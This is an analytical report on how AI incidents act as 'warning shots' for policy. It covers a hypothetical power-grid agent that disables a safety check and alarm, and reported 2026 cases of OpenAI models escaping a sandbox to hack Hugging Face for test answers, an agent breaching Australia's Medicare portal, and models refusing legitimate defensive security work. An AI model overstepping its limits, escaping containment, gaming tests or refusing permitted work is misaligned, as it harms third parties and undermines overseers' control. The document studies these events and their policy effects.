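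The signal concept also covers events other than accidents, since Kasperson and colleagues counted a resignation or the publication of a study as a possible risk event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides a little direct evidence. It surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard, whose median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject tended to shift more. In odds, the median rose from 1 to about 2.3, which is roughly the effect of an incident that is a little over twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, and half of them already put the danger at 50% or more. The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because governments that understood the bomb early responded by building it.

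Others think accidents matter chiefly for what they teach engineers. Governments and the public have plenty of political will to make aircraft safe, and investigators learn from a crash exactly how a real machine failed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this for aviation and for Apollo 1, the 1967 fire that killed three astronauts, after which NASA traced the probable causes and rebuilt the spacecraft. They deny that it holds for AI, because when a model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside.

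If AI accidents are hard to explain, engineers will learn less from them than from air crashes, but the public may find them more frightening. An accident that nobody can explain shows that nobody understands the technology, which is close to what Slovic and his colleagues meant by an informative accident.

### An outage with no deaths

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs, and managers tell it to clear a backlog. A safety check slows the work, so the agent switches it off, along with the alarm that would have alerted the engineers. About 200,000 homes lose power for two hours. Nobody dies, and the company publishes the agent's logs.

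*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, lists the components of each dimension. On dread, the outage scores high for lack of control and involuntary exposure, and fairly high for catastrophic potential if other companies use the same agent. It scores low for deaths and for danger to future generations. On unknown risk, it scores high for being unfamiliar and unobservable, though its effects were immediate. By Slovic's dimensions, the outage therefore has fairly high signal value, much like the faulty steering in a new model of car. If an engineer had caused the same outage by typing a wrong number, its signal value would be closer to that of the bus accident on the icy road. However, the accidents in the 1984 study killed one or two people each, so nobody has tested whether the pattern holds when nobody dies.

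A checklist that AI safety researchers drew up in 2026 gives a less favourable result. It lists eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action against superintelligence. The grades below show how well the outage meets each one.

| Condition | What it requires | The outage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Such an event is plausible | Pass |
| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Pass, if superintelligence is some way off |
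| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Uncertain |
| Sudden | People feel the effects within a short time | Pass |
| Unexpected | Observers had not already predicted it | Uncertain |
| Attribution | People believe AI caused it | Pass, thanks to the logs |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Probable fail |
| Response availability | A policy and well-placed advocates are ready | Depends on the country |

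An AI accident with few casualties might not make a strong impression, judging by an earlier blackout. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, made a far stronger impression. It damaged no equipment but caused petrol shortages and panic buying.

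Backlash is the main reason the verdicts differ. An accident can increase demand for AI, because the obvious remedy for a misbehaving agent is a better agent or a second AI system to watch it. After attackers used its model Claude for a hacking campaign, Anthropic similarly argued that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial for defence. The researchers who drew up the checklist think an AI cyberattack would most likely increase demand for AI in defence, and they expect a pandemic to increase demand for it in medicine. Slovic's dimensions don't cover this effect, perhaps because it rarely occurs with most of the hazards in those studies, such as nuclear reactors.

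The checklist also sets a much higher bar, requiring an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI. Suppose the outage led to a law requiring human approval before an agent changes anything on a power network. That would be a real regulatory response, comparable to the training and inspection rules after Three Mile Island, but it would still be a failure by the checklist's standard.

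### How often have warnings led to policy?

AI Impacts describes 12 warning signs from other technologies and credits 10 of them with some change in policy or practice. The exceptions are extreme weather events, whose effect on climate policy is unclear, and the hypothesis that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory.

Ten out of 12 is not a success rate, because the page collects events that activists used to press for change, and nobody knows how many similar events were forgotten. The ten cases also produced only eight outcomes, since two pairs of cases each led to the same one. The list is better evidence that the response to an event can be out of proportion to its harm. The ten include Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, which harmed nobody, but not COVID-19, which killed millions.

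Dolly also shows that an event can turn people against a technology it has little to do with. European opposition to genetically modified organisms rose sharply between 1996 and 1999, after the cloning and after people began to catch mad cow disease, which came from feeding cattle the remains of other animals. AI Impacts rates both events as having low relevance to genetic modification. Yudkowsky and Soares give the harsher example of the American invasion of Iraq. Some officials had been waiting for an excuse to invade, and they used the September 11 attacks as one. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians who already wanted a ban on superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way.

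Sceptics' favourite example is COVID-19, which caused somewhere between 15 and 35 million excess deaths. Governments have since spent surprisingly little on protective equipment, wastewater monitoring or cleaner indoor air. *Will there be warning shots?* adds that research to make viruses more dangerous was still continuing with few restrictions worldwide in August 2025, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. Under the social amplification framework, disputes among experts should increase public concern, but the dispute over where the virus came from seems to have made it easier to do nothing about laboratories.

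COVID-19 did lead to a binding agreement on pandemic preparedness, which the member states of the World Health Organization adopted in 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. The United States did not join, and the agreement includes no powers of enforcement. The much smaller SARS outbreak of 2003 had led to stronger international reporting rules within two years.

How governments respond to a warning seems to depend more on what they already had ready than on how many people died. Chernobyl produced two international conventions within months, because fallout had crossed borders and the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which both Cold War blocs belonged, could draft them. Fukushima received the same top severity rating in 2011 but led only to a non-binding international plan, although Germany decided to close its reactors. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons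 (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosols, could destroy ozone, but industry delayed regulation for a decade. When researchers found the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, the United Nations already had a framework for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out the gases.

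## What followed the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and confined them to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Around 9 July the models got out, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July, and on 21 July it disclosed that the models were its own. The models had stolen data and got into accounts on other services, but they hurt nobody.

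*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) calls the incident the first publicly verified case of AI models attacking an uninvolved company from start to finish on their own. Anthropic then searched its records and found three similar but less serious incidents, and Meta disclosed another on 6 August.

The event was a nearly ideal test of Slovic and his colleagues' idea of signal value, because the direct harm was small, the event was new, and the developer took more than a week to notice that it had lost control. If signal value matters as much as they thought, the response should have been far out of proportion to the damage.

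### The official response

On 22 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build in a way to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could step in when a model did something risky that its developer had not intended. On 23 July, six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

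In a letter dated 31 July and published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the two leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. The same day, dozens of campaign groups asked for an investigation in Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop tests of this kind until it could show that it ran them safely. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed the company under state consumer protection law on 24 August. In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

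OpenAI also slowed down. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by reward) on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The second pause followed a new incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access, so the July incident doesn't fully explain it.

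Congress has not passed any of the bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. By then the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited a lack of consensus and President Trump's opposition to regulation.

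The proposals have since become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December, when none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | How it would work | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations check the models | No binding federal safety standards |
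| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Relies on outside organisations, not government testers |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act would even let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none. The Republican who co-led the July version of the FRONTIER Act has not formally joined the revised one, so the stronger text may have lost it support. Meanwhile, the White House has acted without Congress. Its new AI task force, the SI Force, has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

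Investigations and draft laws quickly followed the incident, but four and a half months later there was still no new federal statute. The response to Three Mile Island was faster, though the comparison is a little unfair. The NRC could impose new rules because it already licensed every reactor, while no American law requires a licence to train or test an AI model. Some states require developers to report serious incidents, but Covino and colleagues think this one probably fell below the thresholds. Reporting rules based on severity tend to miss small accidents with high signal value.

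### Two accidents with self-driving cars

Self-driving car accidents show what can happen when officials have a permit to withdraw. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The governor suspended Uber's tests in Arizona eight days later, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials thought the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the following year.

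A single casualty badly damaged each firm. The wider effects were weak, and their rival Waymo kept operating in both regions and later expanded. Public attention didn't last either. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 75 self-driving incidents and treats the bursts of media coverage after deaths as short-lived. Officials in Arizona and California did not need lasting public attention, because they could act within weeks under existing rules.

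### Did public opinion change?

The best comparison comes from a Quinnipiac University poll question, asked before and after the July incident, about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points in a year. The figure was 53% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Opinion had worsened before the incident and changed little afterward.

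This is a poor measure of signal value, because someone can fear another escape without expecting AI to make daily life worse. It would be better to ask people how likely they think similar or worse incidents are, but no pollster seems to have done so in both periods.

A large majority of Americans already wanted AI regulation before the incident, so support had little room to grow. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published on 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky one. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The questions differ, so the small gap between the polls is not evidence that support changed.

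Few voters treated AI as an urgent issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a survey from late May and early June in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named it among their two most important issues. An incident could change policy by leading more voters to prioritize AI, even if the share who expect extinction stayed the same.

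Several autumn polls found that the public was worried about AI. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% chose "too fast" over "about right" or "too slow", and that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These single-date results can't show whether concern had risen. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported an increase, but it was published on 22 September, after a second shock.

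Concern has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals now do, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, at 44%. Polls three years apart can't show how much of this change was due to the events of July. But the letter from 15 Republican attorneys general is more surprising given that concern had not grown among conservatives.

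### A resignation in September

The second shock was a public warning rather than an accident. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). A week later Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, and Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*) described this as a rare moment of agreement between the parties.

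Kasperson and colleagues listed resignations on grounds of conscience among high-signal events, and this one fits. The public learned from it what insiders thought of the danger, even though it harmed nobody and revealed no new malfunction. The mechanism differed slightly from the one they described. They expected people to conclude that managers were hiding something, but Hubinger openly confirmed the warning.

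It is much harder to say how much of the September alarm Coxon caused. News of a fourth Anthropic incident came out the next day, and people had been reading about escaped models for seven weeks. The same resignation a year earlier might have drawn little notice.

### Incidents that drew less response

A theory that explains the reaction to Hugging Face should also explain why other incidents drew so little reaction. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, collects several, including a Chinese state hacking campaign that used Anthropic's model Claude and an attack on the Mexican government in which a hacker used Claude and ChatGPT. Biddle adds a military case that CNN reported. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons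 programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship by force.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

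| Incident | Direct harm | What it suggested about control | Who announced it | Policy response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state campaign (reported November 2025) | Several successful intrusions | People directed Claude, which did 80–90% of the work | Anthropic | A congressional hearing shared with other topics |
| Mexican government (December 2025 to February 2026) | Hundreds of millions of records stolen from nine agencies | A hacker directed the models, which did about 75% of the work | Little-known security firms | Almost none |
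| Chinese ship (spring 2026) | None | The military nearly acted on a model's error | CNN, in September | Little or none |
| Australian Medicare (June 2026) | Minor | An agent broke in unexpectedly | OpenAI, in September | The government is planning tougher AI rules |
| Hugging Face (July 2026) | Stolen data | Models escaped and their developer did not notice | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Bills, official letters and subpoenas |

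### Why did the Hugging Face incident stand out?

Direct harm was a poor predictor of the response to these incidents. The Mexican breach did far more damage than the one at Hugging Face but led to almost no response. Slovic's account suggests that novelty and loss of control mattered more. In the Mexican and Chinese campaigns, people used AI as a tool for hacking, which governments have dealt with for decades. In the Hugging Face breach, nobody at OpenAI chose the target. The attorneys general also emphasized OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe, which is close to the perceived incompetence that Burns and colleagues measured in their study of 108 events.

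This explanation doesn't fit the ship incident well. The false report could have started a fight between two nuclear powers, so it should score very high on dread, yet it drew little response. Perhaps that was because a person was supervising the model throughout, but a theory can't predict much if each exception requires a new explanation.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* puts more weight on who delivers the news. OpenAI itself called its incident "unprecedented", while the Mexican case reached the public through little-known security firms. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview broke out of a test environment and posted on public web pages, but the disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document. The timing of the July announcements provides a small natural experiment. Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI did and described it as the work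 of an autonomous AI system, but the bills and official letters came only after OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI's announcement also added the most alarming fact, that the attacker was a developer's own runaway model, so Slovic's explanation fits the five-day gap equally well. Authority alone isn't enough, because Anthropic itself announced the Chinese campaign and got front-page coverage, yet the urgency was gone within a month. Loss of control may not be enough either, judging by the Mythos escape, though Covino and colleagues note that a simulated user had told that model to break out and that it did not go on to attack anyone. Perhaps an incident needs both an authoritative source and a loss of control.

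The essay also grants that an AI escaping to cheat on a test makes a very good story. That is true, but it is hard to use as an explanation for the attention the escape received, since almost any event that gets attention looks like a good story afterwards. A language model nearly causing a naval clash with China would have seemed a good story too.

Work already under way explains the speed of the response better than any of these. In April, Mythos's ability to find software flaws had alarmed national security officials. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, describe how Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June for testing models before release, and how the government then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for two weeks. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act came from a discussion draft that was already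 seven weeks old. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had proposed government testing, and he later cited the incident as proof that it was needed. The states were already investigating OpenAI too. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reported a subpoena from 12 June about the company's advertising and the ways it keeps users engaged.

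The Chinese campaign came earlier, when the White House was still dismissing such risks, which may be why it prompted no action. Groundwork could also explain what followed the ship incident, because the pending bills covered AI developers, not the military's use of their products. It doesn't explain why officials wrote to OpenAI about this particular incident, so it better explains what they did next than what caught their attention.

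These causes are hard to separate because the Hugging Face incident had all of them. It was new, it involved a loss of control, a famous company announced it, it made a good story, and legislators had bills ready. With five incidents and at least four explanations, several combinations of explanations fit the table. Earlier incidents also affected how people reacted to later ones. Australians heard about the Medicare breach after two months of news about escaped models, and might have reacted less if they had heard about it in June. The essay also includes its quieter cases because people had ignored them, so they are not a fair sample of AI incidents.

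### Did the incident feed hype?

Klonick, a law professor, objects that legislators responded to OpenAI's flattering version of events, in which the models were so capable that they broke out. That version makes OpenAI's apology also an advertisement for its models, though Klonick doesn't claim that OpenAI staged the incident. Klonick argues that OpenAI switched off safeguards and built a poor test environment, and that a kill switch is a remedy for an overly powerful machine, not for a careless company. Better remedies would be mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain their models, and liability for harm to others.

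Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* answers the cruder charge that the whole incident was marketing. It points out that OpenAI lost control of its models, that the models attacked one of its partners and that the police became involved. It argues that any benefit from looking powerful probably doesn't outweigh that. The columnist discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic.

Klonick's objection is better, but it doesn't make the incident a false alarm. It concerns which future accidents count as similar. If the models are too capable to contain, every leading developer should expect escapes, but if OpenAI was careless, the danger comes mainly from careless companies. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta make it less likely that OpenAI was unusually careless, though the whole industry could be careless. By December the proposals in Congress included much of what Klonick wanted. The SAFE AI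 Act, for example, would cover models that companies use only internally and make developers liable for harm to third parties.

Others drew nearly the opposite lesson. During the attack, the leading American models refused some of Hugging Face's requests because defensive work looked too much like hacking, so the company used a Chinese model instead. Its chief executive told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, the chipmaker Nvidia formed an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open AI tools for security.
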